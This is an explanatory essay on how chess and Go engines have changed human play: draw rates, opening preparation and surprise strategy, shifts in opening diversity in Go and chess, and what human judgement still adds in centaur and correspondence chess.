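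Rules and prizes also affect draw rates. In the last classical game of the 2018 match, Carlsen offered a draw when he stood about a pawn better. He was much stronger than Caruana at rapid chess, so it made sense to give up that advantage for a rapid tie-break. Other incentives discourage draws. Sonas suggests that short draws declined partly because some tournaments gave three points for a win and one for a draw, or banned early draw offers. In Geneva each win is worth $200,000 from a fund of $2.5 million, according to IANS's *World Chess Championship* (2026).

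Engines are partly responsible for players' caution in the opening. The grandmaster John Nunn told Sonas that many players avoided sharp lines for fear of an idea the opponent had found with a computer, and chose solid defences such as the Petroff and the Berlin instead. An engine can therefore cause a draw even if neither player uses its moves. But players can have other reasons to choose solid openings. Vladimir Kramnik drew all four games in which he used the Berlin against Kasparov in their 2000 title match, when engines were not yet clearly better than the best humans.

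### What a careful comparison would need

A fair test would compare classical games played before and after strong engines became available, between players of similar strength, with the same colours, prizes and drawing rules. It would leave out short agreed draws, or count them separately.

Matching players by rating doesn't control for changes in strength over time. Elo ratings are relative, so if engines made everyone equally stronger, ratings wouldn't rise. Two players rated 2700 today may be far more accurate than two players with that rating in 1985. It would be better to measure players' errors directly with one fixed engine.

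It would also help to know at which move each player's preparation ended. If engines raise the draw rate mainly through memorised moves, players should improve mostly in the opening, but they should also make fewer errors later in the game if engines have helped them understand chess better. The best evidence would come from a period when some players had strong engines and comparable rivals didn't, but engines spread so quickly and privately that it would be hard to reconstruct who had them when.

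We therefore can't tell from the existing figures whether engines have raised the draw rate in classical chess by ten percentage points or not at all. But the figures do show that preparing with a superhuman advisor isn't enough to make nearly every game a draw. In the title matches from 2021 to 2026, 17 of 49 games (35%) had a winner. In the correspondence final of 2022–2025, where players could use engines on every move, every game the players finished was a draw. The extra thinking time can't explain this difference by itself, because correspondence players also had days per move in the 1950s, when most of their games had a winner.

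## Preparing against an opponent who has the same engine

In classical chess, a player can use the engine's advice during a game only by remembering it. Two opponents may find the same best moves at home, but each can memorize only a small part of the engine's analysis, and neither knows which part the other has memorized. Much of modern preparation tries to exploit this.

### From the engine to the player's memory

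Fabiano Caruana described his preparation for the 2018 title match in an interview with Doggers, *Fabiano Caruana On Playing A World Championship, On Carlsen-Nepomniachtchi, And More*. He trained for about three months with a team of four grandmasters. They made the biggest decisions in the first training camp, largely about what to leave out. Carlsen played so many different openings that preparing both main first moves against him would have been too much work. Caruana therefore decided to open mostly with the king's pawn (1.e4) and, as Black, to meet that move with the Petroff Defence. Each grandmaster usually took charge of certain openings, and Caruana checked their analysis and played training games against them.

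To analyse an opening, a helper runs an engine on a position, records the best moves and their evaluations, and repeats this for each reply the opponent might choose. The number of lines grows quickly. If each side had three reasonable moves at every turn, there would be 59,049 lines after five moves by each player.

Faster computers don't solve this problem. Skolkovo's *Russian Chess Grandmaster Uses Zhores Supercomputer to Train for Tournament* reports that Ian Nepomniachtchi's team used a supercomputer to assess tens of millions of positions a second before the tournament that made him Carlsen's next challenger. Stockfish had already reached about that speed in its 2017 match against AlphaZero.

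The team therefore has to prune the tree, and the engine's evaluations only partly show what should stay. A player's guide on Lichess advises using the engine to judge moves, not to find them, because the opponent will be choosing moves without one. It suggests looking for the moves a person would naturally make and checking what happens after them. In one example, Black castles and lets White win material. White is objectively better, but White's natural moves don't work well. Someone has to notice this difficulty and decide to keep the line. The guide then recommends cutting the file down.

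The last step is to memorise the file. The grandmaster Luke McShane points out in *Too much and not enough* (2024) that a player can store a line on a computer without knowing it. Caruana found that if he crammed a line before a game, he might have forgotten all of it three days later, while positions he had actually played stayed with him much longer. During a game he often recognises a position but has to calculate to recover the details. Even so, Levene and Bar-Ilan wrote in the mid-2000s, in *Comparing Typical Opening Move Choices Made by Humans and Chess Engines*, that experts commonly played about the first 15 moves from memory.

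The work continues during a match. In 2016 Carlsen had only one assistant with him in New York. The others stayed in Norway, where the time difference let them work in the daytime. In 2018 Caruana's planned line against one branch of the Sicilian Defence turned out badly, so between games his team prepared a different one, which caused Carlsen significant problems.

A strong engine doesn't guarantee sound preparation. Shortly after the 2018 match against Carlsen, Caruana's team discovered that his main line in the Petroff had been losing by force. Carlsen could only have found the refutation by chance, and he didn't. Caruana said in 2021 that the newer engines would spot such a mistake instantly. But his team could have found it in 2018 by checking the line more carefully with the engines they had.

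### How long a surprise lasts

A novelty, a move nobody has played before in a known position, is most useful the first time it is played. Organisers broadcast top games live, so rivals can analyse the new move with an engine during the game. Within hours they may know the best reply, and the next opponent can memorise it.

The former world champion Viswanathan Anand told Lichess in 2026 that opening specialists could once keep their advantage because it was hard to catch up with them. He recalled a story that the Soviet grandmaster Geller could learn a new opening in about six months. Anand thinks two hours might now be enough to learn the moves, although the finer points take longer.

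Players have adapted by using ideas once and moving on. In *Inside Team Carlsen* (Schulz, 2016), Carlsen's assistant Peter Heine Nielsen said the team had been a bit afraid to repeat its variations, and he described most of Carlsen's openings with White in the 2016 match as "one game ideas". Carlsen played two of them, the Trompowsky and the Colle, simply to surprise Sergey Karjakin. *A mental heavyweight championship bout* (Wei, 2013) quotes Anand's estimate that an unusual idea had four or five times its normal value in a title match, because the predictable moves were on a computer.

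These are only players' impressions. A better test would track many novelties through a database and measure how their results changed with each later game.

Openings that don't depend on surprise can last for decades. Defector describes the Berlin Defence as Black's dominant drawing weapon against the Ruy Lopez since Kramnik revived it in 2000, and it still works even though every opponent expects it. Nielsen thought that computer preparation generally helped Black, and Caruana felt that both players' preparation in 2018 had worked well with Black and less well with White. This makes sense if Black is satisfied with equality, because Black can then use a line that holds up even when the opponent has studied it, whereas White usually needs a surprise.

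### Why players don't always choose the engine's first move

Suppose White can play main line A or sideline B, and Black has time to prepare properly for only one of them. The table shows how much White scores above half a point, which is an even score. The numbers are invented.

| | Black prepared A | Black prepared B |
|---|---|---|
| White plays A | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| White plays B | 0.08 | 0.00 |

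A is objectively the better line. It gains White 0.02 more than B, whether or not Black has prepared for the line played.

If White always plays A, Black will prepare A and White will gain only 0.02. If White always plays B, Black will prepare B and White will gain nothing. Now suppose White plays A with probability p. White's average gain is:

- 0.02p + 0.08(1 − p) if Black prepares A
- 0.10p if Black prepares B

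Black will prepare whichever line makes White's gain smaller, so White does best by choosing p so that the gain is the same against either line. That value of p is 0.5, which gives White a gain of 0.05.

Black can do a similar calculation. If Black prepares A with probability q, White gains 0.02q + 0.10(1 − q) by playing A and 0.08q by playing B. These are equal when q is 0.625, and White again gains 0.05.

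White therefore plays the weaker line half the time, which gains two and a half times as much as always playing the better one. This mixed strategy works even if Black knows the probabilities. Black benefits only by finding out which line White will play in the next game.

During the 2018 world championship match against Carlsen, a video of Caruana's training camp briefly showed a laptop screen with the name of a Petroff line on it. Caruana didn't change his plans, and he drew with that line in the penultimate game. In his view, anyone who saw the screen could learn only that he had looked at the line at some point in the past year. His own team faced the same uncertainty about Carlsen. They put a lot of effort into the Marshall Attack, which Carlsen was mainly playing at the time, though they assumed at least a 50% chance that he would play something else. Carlsen did choose another opening,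 one they had paid less attention to.

Randomising can help human chess players because they can't always work out the best reply at the board, so it matters what they studied beforehand, and they choose that in secret. *Does randomization matter in dynamic games* (2019) proves that players gain nothing by randomising in a game like chess, where the best move stays best even if the opponent expects it, but the proof assumes that players can always work out the best reply.

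In Fog of War chess, players can't see the whole board. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) explains that an opponent who knows your fixed strategy can predict all your moves and is effectively playing ordinary chess, while you still can't see their moves. The paper gives an opening position in which White gains almost a full pawn on average by usually bringing out a knight but occasionally moving the queen instead. Black has no reply that deals with both threats.

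### How bad can a sideline be?

The same model shows how much quality White can give up for surprise. Suppose an improved engine shows that B is 0.05 worse than everyone thought. Playing B now gains White 0.03 if Black prepared A, and loses 0.05 if Black prepared B. White still does best by playing A and B equally often, but Black now prepares for B only about 6% of the time, and White's average gain falls to 0.025.

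If B is more than 0.06 worse than in the original table, White should stop playing it completely, because A would then be better even against an opponent who had prepared only for A. In some openings, a player sacrifices a pawn for active play that isn't objectively worth it. *Gambits* (2021) predicts that these openings will similarly become less common and less successful as players get stronger and prepare better with engines.

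Elite players describe the same limit. Caruana says they now look for small deviations that probably won't bring an advantage but that the opponent may not know well. The line also needs a "safety net" so that they don't lose if the opponent does know it. In ChessBase's *We're flooded with information* (2026), Anand says it is hard to create chances if the opponent has prepared the same line, so players look for unusual ideas. In *How To Prepare Openings* (2024), the grandmaster Emilio Cordova advises players to choose their own moves first and then check them with the engine. He argues that they will understand these lines better than ones they copied and memorised.

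The model is much simpler than real preparation, in which players choose among dozens of lines and can study several of them to different depths. But it may explain why sidelines survive. If Black could learn both lines fully, White would gain 0.02 from A and nothing from B, and would always play A. The variety depends on the limits of human memory, so this kind of surprise is worth very little in correspondence chess, where players don't have to rely on memory.

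### Two openings from the 2026 title match

In game 3 in Geneva, Gukesh used a rare branch of the Berlin against Sindarov and played his first 15 moves in about two minutes, IANS reports. Lichess' *Thematic WCC Game 3* (2026) says Sindarov thought for 10 minutes after Black's ninth move. Sindarov said afterwards that his team had looked at Gukesh's fifth move, "but not that deep", according to The Pioneer's *Gukesh out-prepares Sindarov as third game ends in draw* (2026). Gukesh's preparation gained him time but not a better position, and he said he knew the position was roughly equal, with a slightly ugly pawn structure for Black. Sindarov had about eight seconds left when he made his 40th move, which earned him extra time, and he drew the game.

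Gukesh's opening surprise in game 10 didn't last long. Sindarov had played the Petroff in game 4, so Gukesh had eight days to prepare for it. His new eighth move, a queen move, avoided a great deal of known theory. But one move later Sindarov made a strange rook move, and Lichess reports that Gukesh thought for more than twenty minutes. Within two moves of the novelty, both players were working out their moves for themselves.

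Gukesh gained less from his other sidelines with White. In game 2 he chose the London System, a cautious opening, and ChessBase's *World Championship Game 2* (2026) reports that Sindarov was well prepared for it. Gukesh soon repeated moves for a draw. In game 8 he tried an unusual second move in the English Opening, and Sindarov drew comfortably. These games resemble the bottom-right cell of the table, where White plays a sideline that Black has prepared for and gains nothing.

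The match score also affects what is worth playing. By game 9 Gukesh was two points behind, and he answered 1.e4 with the Modern Defence, which is very rare in title matches. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 9* (2026) describes the choice as an attempt to create winning chances. He stood slightly better at first, then came close to losing, but Sindarov blundered and the game was drawn. The model assumes that players want the highest average score, but a player who needs wins may reasonably accept a lower average in return for fewer draws.

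### Freestyle chess

Freestyle chess, also called Chess960 or Fischer Random, shuffles the starting position. The former world champion Bobby Fischer proposed it to counter the growth of opening theory. A team can't prepare openings in any depth for all 960 possible starting positions, so players have to think for themselves almost from the first move. They can still train with engines to improve their general play.

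FIDE held its first official world championship under the Freestyle name in Weissenhaus, Germany, on 13–15 February 2026. Carlsen beat Caruana 2.5–1.5 in the final and won $100,000 (Behrend, 2026, *Magnus Carlsen wins 2026 FIDE Freestyle World Championship*).

The eight players first played each other once. Of these 28 games, 8 were draws, or 29%, according to the results table in Crowther (2026), *FIDE Freestyle Chess World Championship 2026*, compared with 65% in the classical title matches since 2021. But we can't attribute the difference to the shuffled pieces, because the Freestyle players had just 10 minutes each, plus five seconds a move, and faster play means more mistakes. The sample is also so small that the results would fit an underlying draw rate of anywhere from about 15% to 47%.

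The knockout games were slower, with 25 minutes per player plus 10 seconds a move. Three of the four games in the final were draws, and so were three of the four in the match for third place. Players missed wins in several of these draws. ChessBase's *Carlsen's 21st official world title* (2026) describes an ending in which Vincent Keymer was three pawns ahead and failed to win. In the last game of the final, Carlsen made a serious mistake with seconds left, and Caruana overlooked the knight retreat that would have punished it.

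The results are also weak evidence about who benefits when players can't prepare openings. Carlsen's victory fits the idea that the best player should win when nobody can rely on memorised openings, since he is the top-rated classical player. But he won the first stage by only half a point, and his one win in the final came from a lost position. Sindarov, who now leads the classical title match, finished last of the eight. He played only 14 games there, all of them fast, so his result is little evidence that he relies heavily on preparation. To measure what preparation contributes, organisers would need to have the same players play many games from both the normal and the shuffled starting positions, with the same time limits.

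## Whether shared engines narrow the range of play

A shared engine gives every player the same recommendations, which should make their games more alike, but players also gain from choosing moves that a rival has not prepared for. Game records can show which effect is stronger. Since professional Go players got superhuman engines, they have concentrated on far fewer corner sequences, although their choice of the first two moves has changed little. The chess records are harder to interpret.

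### How to measure variety

Counting the different openings that people play is a poor measure of variety, because one opening may appear in half of all games and another only once. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, uses an effective number of variants instead. If p is the share of games that begin with a given opening, then:

H = −Σ p ln p

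effective number = e^H

The effective number of openings is e^H, where H is the Shannon entropy. If players choose four openings equally often, the effective number is 4. If they play one of the four in 70% of games and each of the others in 10%, it falls to about 2.6. In the Go games that Beheim studied, players began with 256 different pairs of first moves, but the eight most common pairs covered 90% of the games and the effective number was 11.1.

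Beheim also measures how much the mix of openings changes from one year to the next, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each year's shares with the average of the two years. It is zero if the mix stays the same and largest if the two years have no opening in common. It measures only change, so if every player switched to a new opening in one year and then stuck with it, the divergence would rise that year and return to zero the next.

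Diversity is also different from novelty. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) defines novelty as a property of a single work compared with earlier ones, and diversity as a property of a whole set of works. If every player adopted the same new move, the first game with it would be novel, but the games as a whole would become less diverse.

A fourth measure is the share of human moves that match the engine's choice. This share can rise because players copy the engine or because they find the best moves without it.

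### Corner sequences in Go

Two Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, usually starting in the corners. Over the centuries, players worked out standard corner sequences that leave both sides about equal. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied how professionals used these sequences from 2003 to 2021. They defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner and compared the years before and after February 2017, when the program Leela gave players their first chance to study with an AI like AlphaGo.

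The four most common patterns together made up a steady 8–13% of the total before 2017, and as much as 37% soon afterwards. The sum of the squared shares of all the patterns also rose, from about 0.005 to about 0.05. The reciprocal of this sum is another kind of effective number, one that gives less weight to rare patterns. By that measure, professionals went from the equivalent of about 200 equally common patterns to about 20.

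They also abandoned the patterns they had favoured. The most common pattern of the AI period had almost never appeared before 2017, and its share soon reached 18.7%. By the engine's estimates, the new patterns leave the two sides better balanced than the old ones did, so players gave up variety for better moves.

The best players converged the most. In 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns that the top tenth of professionals used and 52.6% of those that the bottom tenth used. Choi and colleagues suggest that stronger players are better at working out why the engine's patterns are good, and therefore better at playing the moves that follow. An engine gives its evaluation without an explanation, so a weaker player who copies a pattern may not know what to do next.

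The study has no comparison group of professionals without engines, so it can't completely rule out some other change in 2017. But the concentration had been flat for well over a decade and then roughly tripled just after players got access to a strong engine. It is hard to think of another cause that fits this timing.

Professional Go players also began to agree with engines more often at about the same time. Gao (2022), in *PGD*, used the engine KataGo to analyse 98,043 professional games from 1950 to 2021. After 2016, players' moves matched KataGo's recommended moves much more often in the first 50 moves, but only a little more often after that. We would expect this if players memorise engine lines, because later positions are too varied to prepare. Gao, Zhang and Li (2022), in *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)*, report the same result for 98,525 games, but these come from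 the same database, so this isn't independent confirmation.

Copying can't explain all of the agreement. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) describes research that replayed 300 years of Go games with a program similar to AlphaGo's successor. Human moves grew closer to the program's choices throughout that period, and did so much faster from 2017. Players in earlier centuries had no engine to copy, so they must have found many of the same moves themselves.

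### New moves

Players can settle on fewer patterns and still come up with new moves. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. For each game, they found the first move that produced a sequence not seen earlier in their records. They subtracted that move's number from 60 to get a Novelty Index, so a game that becomes unique at move 10 scores 50 and one that does so at move 20 scores 40.

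The index fell for decades because each year's games make it harder to play something new. The index rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong programs in 2017.

The quality of the moves also improved after AlphaGo, following 66 years of little improvement. Shin and colleagues used KataGo to estimate how much each human move lowered the player's chance of winning, compared with the engine's own choice. Before AI, the move that made a game unique lowered the chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points more than other moves did, after adjusting for the player and the move number. Afterwards the difference was only about 0.1 points.

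One explanation is that players were simply reciting the engine's moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 40% of all the human moves matched KataGo's first choice. When they left these out, the remaining moves still improved after 2016.
- Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games are already unique by move 21 and players can hardly have memorised the positions.
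- Players' replies improved even when the opponent had just departed from the engine's recommended line.
- They added 600,000 moves from engine games to the records, as if the engine had played them just before AlphaGo's victory. Human games still became unique earlier than before, so players weren't only repeating sequences that an engine had shown them.

Memorisation is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation. The tests are less able to rule out looser copying, because a move that differs from KataGo's first choice could be its second choice, or the first choice of whichever program the player used at home.

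Games became unique earlier even as players used fewer corner patterns. These findings are compatible because the Novelty Index is based on the whole sequence of moves, so a game made entirely of fashionable patterns can still be new. A Go board has four corners, and players who choose among only four patterns in each can still produce 256 combinations (4⁴), before counting the different orders in which they might play the corners. A sudden change of fashion also raises novelty for a while, because the new patterns are missing from the older records.

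### The first two moves over four centuries

Beheim analyzed 118,348 games played between humans from 1600 to 2024 and reached a different conclusion about AI's influence. The main results concern only each player's first move. Years with more games would tend to look more varied, so Beheim repeatedly drew 100 games at random from each period and averaged the results.

Variety fell from a postwar peak in the early 1980s to a low in 1996. It reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and rose moderately after superhuman engines arrived. The divergence between years spiked in 2018 and has since returned to its earlier level. Moves 3 to 5 show a similar spike.

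Beheim concludes that AI's effect on Go openings was small and brief by historical standards. In the early 1930s, by comparison, young professionals in Japan tried many radically new openings, most of which had died out by the 1990s. The main families of openings established in the twentieth century have survived AlphaGo.

This doesn't contradict the finding about corner patterns, because the first two moves are too few to show narrowing that happens later. Suppose players choose equally among ten pairs of first moves, and then equally among ten ways to continue from each pair, so that they use 100 sequences. If engine analysis leads them to play only the best continuation from each pair, the effective number of sequences falls from 100 to 10, but the effective number of first pairs is still 10.

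Something like this seems to have happened in one large family of openings, in which the players begin in adjacent corners, each on the point four lines in from both edges. Beheim traced the common continuations up to the seventh move and found that this family gained a great many branches between 1992 and 2015, then lost some in the AI period. A related family that starts in diagonally opposite corners kept about the same number.

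The return to low divergence shows that players stopped changing their openings so quickly, not that they went back to their old ones. Over a longer period, the yearly swings in the popularity of first moves have grown since the internet arrived, with a short peak after AlphaGo's victory. Professionals now alternate quickly among a handful of standard openings, whereas in earlier centuries a large variety of openings slowly replaced one another. A player today may therefore face few different openings in any one year but still have to keep up with quick changes in which ones are popular.

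### Later in the game

Even if players' openings become more alike, the rest of their games may not. Choi and colleagues found that after 2017 professionals spent less time on the standard patterns and more on the later stages, which they can't prepare for with an engine.

Those later stages have become more complicated. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured what they call strategic tension in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They treated groups of stones and contested areas as a network. KataGo estimated who would own each point at the end of the game, and two parts of the board had a strong link if an extra stone tended to change the estimates for both. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links. It is high when one move can affect many parts of the board and low when each local fight can be settled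 separately.

Tension over the first 200 moves rose during the period, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its old level. Since 2016, tension in professional games has come close to that in Leela Zero's, an engine modelled on AlphaGo's successor. General improvement probably doesn't explain this, because among amateurs tension falls as players get stronger, and beginners create it by accident through tangled local fights.

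The rise began around 2008, though, when no program could yet beat a top professional, so superhuman engines can't have started it. The sample is also fairly small, at about 150 games for each four-year period. Cerioli and colleagues link the early part of the rise to the first programs that chose moves by simulating random games, but they show only that the two happened at about the same time.

The tension in their games suggests that players didn't respond to engines by making the game simpler after the opening. It doesn't measure variety, because every professional could be playing complicated games in much the same way. Professionals still make far more mistakes after the opening than during it. In games that either side could still win, recent professionals almost never lost three or more points with a single move during the first 40 moves. In the middle of the game, 5–10% of their moves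 were errors of that size, and the rate approached 15% near the end.

### Opening choice in chess

Chess openings became more varied for centuries before engines existed. McGrath and colleagues calculated that the entropy of White's first move in recorded games rose from 0.33 bits between 1400 and 1800, when nearly everyone advanced the king's pawn, to 1.87 bits in top-level play at the end of the twentieth century. This is equivalent to going from about 1.3 equally common first moves to about 3.7.

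By contrast, AlphaZero narrowed its range of first moves during training, from all 20 being about equally likely to the equivalent of about seven. This was still a wider range than human players were using. A superhuman engine need not push people towards a single first move, because several are about equally good.

*Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* (Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman, 2023) covers 3.45 million games played from 1971 to 2019 between players rated 2000 or higher. The popularity of each first move stayed mostly constant, even though engines went from weak to superhuman during this period. Choices deeper in the opening changed much more. In the Najdorf Sicilian, a position that arises after five moves by each side, White's pawn move f4 became almost obsolete, while the pawn move h3 quickly became popular. Three other moves were common throughout. This looks more like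 one move replacing another than a general narrowing.

For some moves, players seem to have favoured options because they were rare, as we would expect if they wanted to surprise their opponents. Lappo and colleagues think that engines and online broadcasts of tournaments may have influenced the patterns they found. But their model covers how common a move is, how well it scores and whether top players use it, not who had access to an engine, so it can't isolate the engine's effect.

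A further difficulty is that greater skill alone can narrow a player's choices. *Quantifying human performance in chess* finds that beginners vary their first move with White more than strong players do. Strong players may have less need to, because they can reach many openings from the same first move. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (2011) finds that players rated around 1720 stayed within known openings for about 14 half-moves (moves by one side) on average, and masters for about 18.

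These two studies compare skill levels, not periods. But they suggest that if everyone learned more opening theory from engines, games would follow known moves for longer and a novelty index would fall, even if players were just as inventive. This makes the rise in novelty in Go more striking.

Many players believe that engines have made chess more uniform. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people, most of them from universities that had sent teams to a tournament in Bologna in September 2025. Sixty percent agreed that heavy reliance on AI had flattened differences in style. The sample was small and made up of volunteers, and the question followed a passage describing the worry that engines make everyone play alike, which may have encouraged people to agree.

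In the same survey, however, 80% of respondents thought that professionals could be recognised from their moves alone, and 61% thought that even a modern elite grandmaster has a dominant style. But when Frisoni and colleagues asked them to label ten leading grandmasters as, for example, attacking or defensive, they agreed strongly on only four. Impressions of style are therefore a weak substitute for measurements of the moves.

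### Databases, the internet and a merged community

Superhuman engines cannot have caused the decline in the variety of Go openings before 2012. Beheim attributes it to players becoming better connected. Professionals usually discuss a game together after finishing it, so a record of who played whom also shows how ideas could spread. Beheim used these records to identify groups of players who mostly faced one another. After the war, variety was highest when there were many small groups, and it fell as a few large groups replaced them.

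In a connected community, everyone soon hears the same verdict on an opening, so it is less likely to survive in one group after another has rejected it. Even a human adviser can have a large effect in such a community. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest Go players of the twentieth century, criticised a particular eighth move that professionals had been playing more and more often, with respectable results. It disappeared from their games soon afterwards.

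Experiments with groups of people support the general idea. According to Youngblood and colleagues, groups in which everyone is connected quickly agree on the same solution, which helps with easy problems. Partly connected groups keep enough variety to reach complex innovations that the fully connected ones never find. The researchers argue that anyone who blames AI for convergence must separate the AI's effect from that of the network that spread its advice.

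In Go, one opening began to displace many rarer ones around 1985, before online servers arrived in the early 1990s, so the internet can't have started the decline in variety. International tournaments are a more plausible cause, since they became regular in the mid-1970s and the first world championships followed in 1988. Tournaments also gradually raised the points that White receives for moving second, from 4.5 to 6.5, which affects how aggressively each side needs to open. Beheim's evidence is a correlation within a single history, so we can't tell how much each of these changes contributed.

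Better connections are a poor explanation for the rise in the share of the top four corner patterns. Professionals had online servers and large game archives throughout 2003 to 2016, but the share didn't rise until they could consult a strong engine. The servers and archives probably made the change faster, because players could see at once which of the engine's patterns their rivals had adopted.

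A merged community therefore most likely narrowed the first moves of Go before 2012, and engines most likely narrowed the corner sequences after 2017. These two causes are harder to separate in chess, because databases, online play and superhuman engines all spread during the same two decades.

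## What human judgement still contributes

A player with a superhuman engine still has to choose which positions it examines, judge which of its lines a person could handle, and guess what the opponent will do. In classical chess and Go, the player must also remember the analysis and play on unaided when it runs out. Engines have taken over some of this work since 2005, and the evidence that people still contribute is much stronger for some of these tasks than for others.

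### Teams of people and engines

In 1998 Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both could consult a computer during play. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. In his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov wrote that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

In 2005 the chess site Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, in which entrants could use any help they liked. Several grandmasters took part with strong computers, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary ones. Kasparov credited their skill at getting the programs to analyse the right positions deeply. He concluded that a weak player with a good process could beat a strong player with a worse one.

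*Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compares ordinary chess tournaments with tournaments for human-engine teams and for engines. Skill at ordinary chess was unrelated, or even negatively related, to success with engines. Some people still did consistently better than others, so working with an engine seems to be a separate skill.

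If stronger chess players do worse in tournaments that allow engines, it might be because they overrule the engine too often. But it could also be because of who enters, since a weak player probably wouldn't join without being unusually good with computers, while a grandmaster might enter relying only on their chess skill.

Teams of humans and engines apparently kept an edge over unaided engines for some years. Kevin Kelly reported in *Wired* in 2014 that teams had won 53 games in that year's Freestyle Battle and engines 42, though these totals mean little without the number of games each played. Human-engine teams are now found mainly in correspondence chess, where every serious player works with an engine.

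### Choosing what the engine examines

Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd correspondence world championship, gives the most detailed account of how a person can improve on an engine's first answer. Edwards (2023), *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, describes his 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. On move 12 Edwards moved a bishop to d3, which engines and strong players had dismissed because Black can answer with a series of moves that traps a white knight at the edge of the board.

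At the end of that series, however, White can sacrifice the bishop on h7 and win by force. Edwards says engines rejected the sacrifice for days. Their evaluation changed only when he made them search very deeply from the position after it.

Edwards suspects that engines avoid looking further into lines that seem lost early in the analysis. This is plausible because engines save time by searching unpromising moves less deeply, and they can misjudge a good move as unpromising. The alpha-beta shortcut, by contrast, never discards a better move. A person who has another reason to believe in a move can make the engine search it further. Edwards had written a book about this bishop sacrifice, which is probably why he thought of it.

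Lobanov saw the danger on move 14, too late to save the game. Soon afterwards Anand reached the same position and played a different 12th move.

But the game tested more than human judgement. Edwards himself says he beat Lobanov partly because Russian players couldn't get powerful computers.

Another example in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* involves judging an ending. An opening book gave only one move for White, castling on move 21, and engines of the time rated it highly because it left White a pawn ahead. But it led to the blockaded ending described earlier, which White can't win. Edwards moved a rook instead and aimed for an ending with a rook and bishop on each side. That ending was winning, but the win was too many moves away for the engines to find. His opponent, Carlos Cruzado Duenas, resigned on move 77.

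In a 2014 semi-final against Trygve Hagen, Edwards found a new plan in a well-known position. White players usually castled on either side or left the king in the centre. Edwards instead walked his king to the queenside and brought a rook into play in front of his pawns. Here too, the engines evaluated the plan favourably only after he gave them positions from later in it.

In each of these games, Edwards supplied an idea and the engine checked it. But he chose the games as examples of success, and he doesn't say how many of his other ideas the engine correctly rejected. The games also predate the strong neural-network engines, which he thinks have made it nearly impossible to win this way.

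### Whether people still add anything in correspondence chess

Edwards thinks human judgement still contributes to correspondence chess. He says the best players don't let the computer choose their moves, because it often rates several moves almost equally and its first choice among them is arbitrary. In positions with a fixed pawn structure, he studies every grandmaster game that reached the same structure and then looks for a long-term plan.

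He also says White should avoid long forced sequences, because they let Black's engine find and verify a path to a draw. He gives three of his own games from the final as examples, in which he played Black and let the computer find the draw. But he warns players not to indulge their human preferences. Playing his own favourite defence, the Kan Sicilian, would risk a loss in correspondence chess.

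Some players disagree with him. In *ELO rating*, a discussion on the Lichess forum, one user points to a 2024 ICCF candidates event that had produced 136 draws and one win. The loser of that game had made a large blunder that wasn't among the engine's top five moves.

Another user in the thread argued that people are essential in the opening, where engines can't calculate far enough ahead, and linked to a decisive game from a qualifying event as evidence that engines could still improve. The first user checked the game and found that Black had captured with the wrong piece. Even the weak engine that runs in a browser on Lichess immediately identified the capture as losing, so the game showed a person making the team worse.

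Both sides have suggested essentially the same test. The sceptic predicts that someone could draw every game in ICCF events by running Stockfish for three minutes a move, but doesn't know anyone who could be bothered to try. Edwards says it is a fantasy to think a laptop running Stockfish would be enough, and challenges anyone who believes it to prove it.

His title doesn't settle whether human judgement still helps, because one of his two wins came from a clerical error and one of the two players he beat was Bock, who lost to almost everyone. People have clearly lost games by ignoring the engine, and we can credit very few recent top-level wins to human ideas. People might still be helping in drawn games, by sometimes avoiding a position that their engine would have misplayed. The proposed test would detect this, because an engine playing alone would then lose some games.

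### Judging which lines a person can handle

Classical players have to consider how difficult a line is because they can't consult an engine during the game. Correspondence players hardly need to, since they can ask the engine again at every move. Suppose line A wins if White finds four difficult moves in a row and loses if White misses one, while line B is a certain draw. An engine will recommend A. But if White has an 80% chance of finding each move, A scores an average of only 0.41 points (0.8⁴), so B is better because a draw scores 0.5. If White has a 90% chance of finding each move, A averages 0.66 points and is the better choice.

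Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, proposes a way to measure this kind of difficulty. It starts from the gap Δ between the engine's evaluations of the best and second-best moves. The larger the gap, the easier the best move should be to spot. The chance that a player picks the best of the two is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

Δ₀ describes the player's skill, in centipawns. Barthelemy sets it at 10 for experts, 50 for intermediate players and 100 for beginners. To follow a line of eight half-moves, a player has to find the best move for both sides each time, so the difficulty of the whole line is:

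S = −log₂(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈)

S runs from 0 bits, when every move is obvious, to 8 bits, when every choice is a coin toss. If the best move in a line is always 30 centipawns better than the next best, an expert finds each move with probability 0.95 and the whole line with probability 0.68, so S is about 0.6 bits. A beginner finds each move with probability 0.57 and the whole line with probability about 0.01, so S is 6.4 bits. Barthelemy treats anything above 4 bits as hard for a person to process.

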